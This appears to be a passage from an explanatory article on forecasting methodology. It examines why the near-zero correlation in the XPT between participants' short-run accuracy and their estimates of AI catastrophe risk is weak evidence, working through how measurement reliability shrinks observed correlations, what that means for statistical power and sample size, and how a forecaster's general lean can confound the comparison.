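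A forecaster's lean also affects how much their track record supports their estimate of catastrophe. If someone gives high numbers for everything to do with AI, that habit may explain both their successful benchmark forecasts and their high estimate of risk, in which case the successes don't separately support the estimate. The same problem applies to a forecaster who gives low probabilities for every dramatic event. He will be right about most of them, but his low estimate for AI may just reflect that habit.

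### What a missing correlation can hide

In the XPT, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. This is weak evidence against the idea that short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts, because both measurements are very noisy and noise makes correlations look smaller than they are.

The usual way to describe the noise is reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them. If luck explained all the variation, reliability would be 0. If a repeat of the test gave everyone exactly the same score, it would be 1. The observed correlation is then roughly

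$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{accuracy}} \times R_{\text{risk}}}$$

where the two *R*s are the reliabilities of the accuracy and risk measures. Suppose accuracy has a reliability of 0.3, because a few dozen questions leave much to luck, and stated risk has 0.8, because people mostly give the same answer when asked again. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.24, or about 0.15.

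A correlation of that size would have only about a one in two chance of being statistically significant among all 169 XPT participants, and about a one in three chance among the 110 or so who finished. If these reliabilities are about right, an observed correlation of exactly zero among 169 people is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.31 to 0.31, so the most accurate forecasters could be somewhat more or somewhat less worried than the rest.

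The institute looked at several kinds of risk and found no link to short-run accuracy for any of them. Finding the same result for each risk adds less evidence than it seems to, because every comparison used the same noisy accuracy scores. If some forecasters ranked at the top by luck, that error affected the results for all the risks.

With the reliabilities above, a study would need about 360 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Alternatively, it could ask the same people roughly 200 questions of the same kind instead of 38, which would raise the reliability of the accuracy measure from 0.3 to 0.7. The observed correlation would then be 0.22, and 169 people would usually be enough to detect it.

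Finding a correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates would still leave most of the dispute unresolved. A true correlation of 0.3 means that accuracy accounts for 9% of the variation in people's risk estimates. The correlation could also arise because the accurate people always expect a lot from AI and the questions covered only years of fast progress. When the next XPT questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on long-run risk. It will have more questions by then, though many will depend on the same few AI companies.
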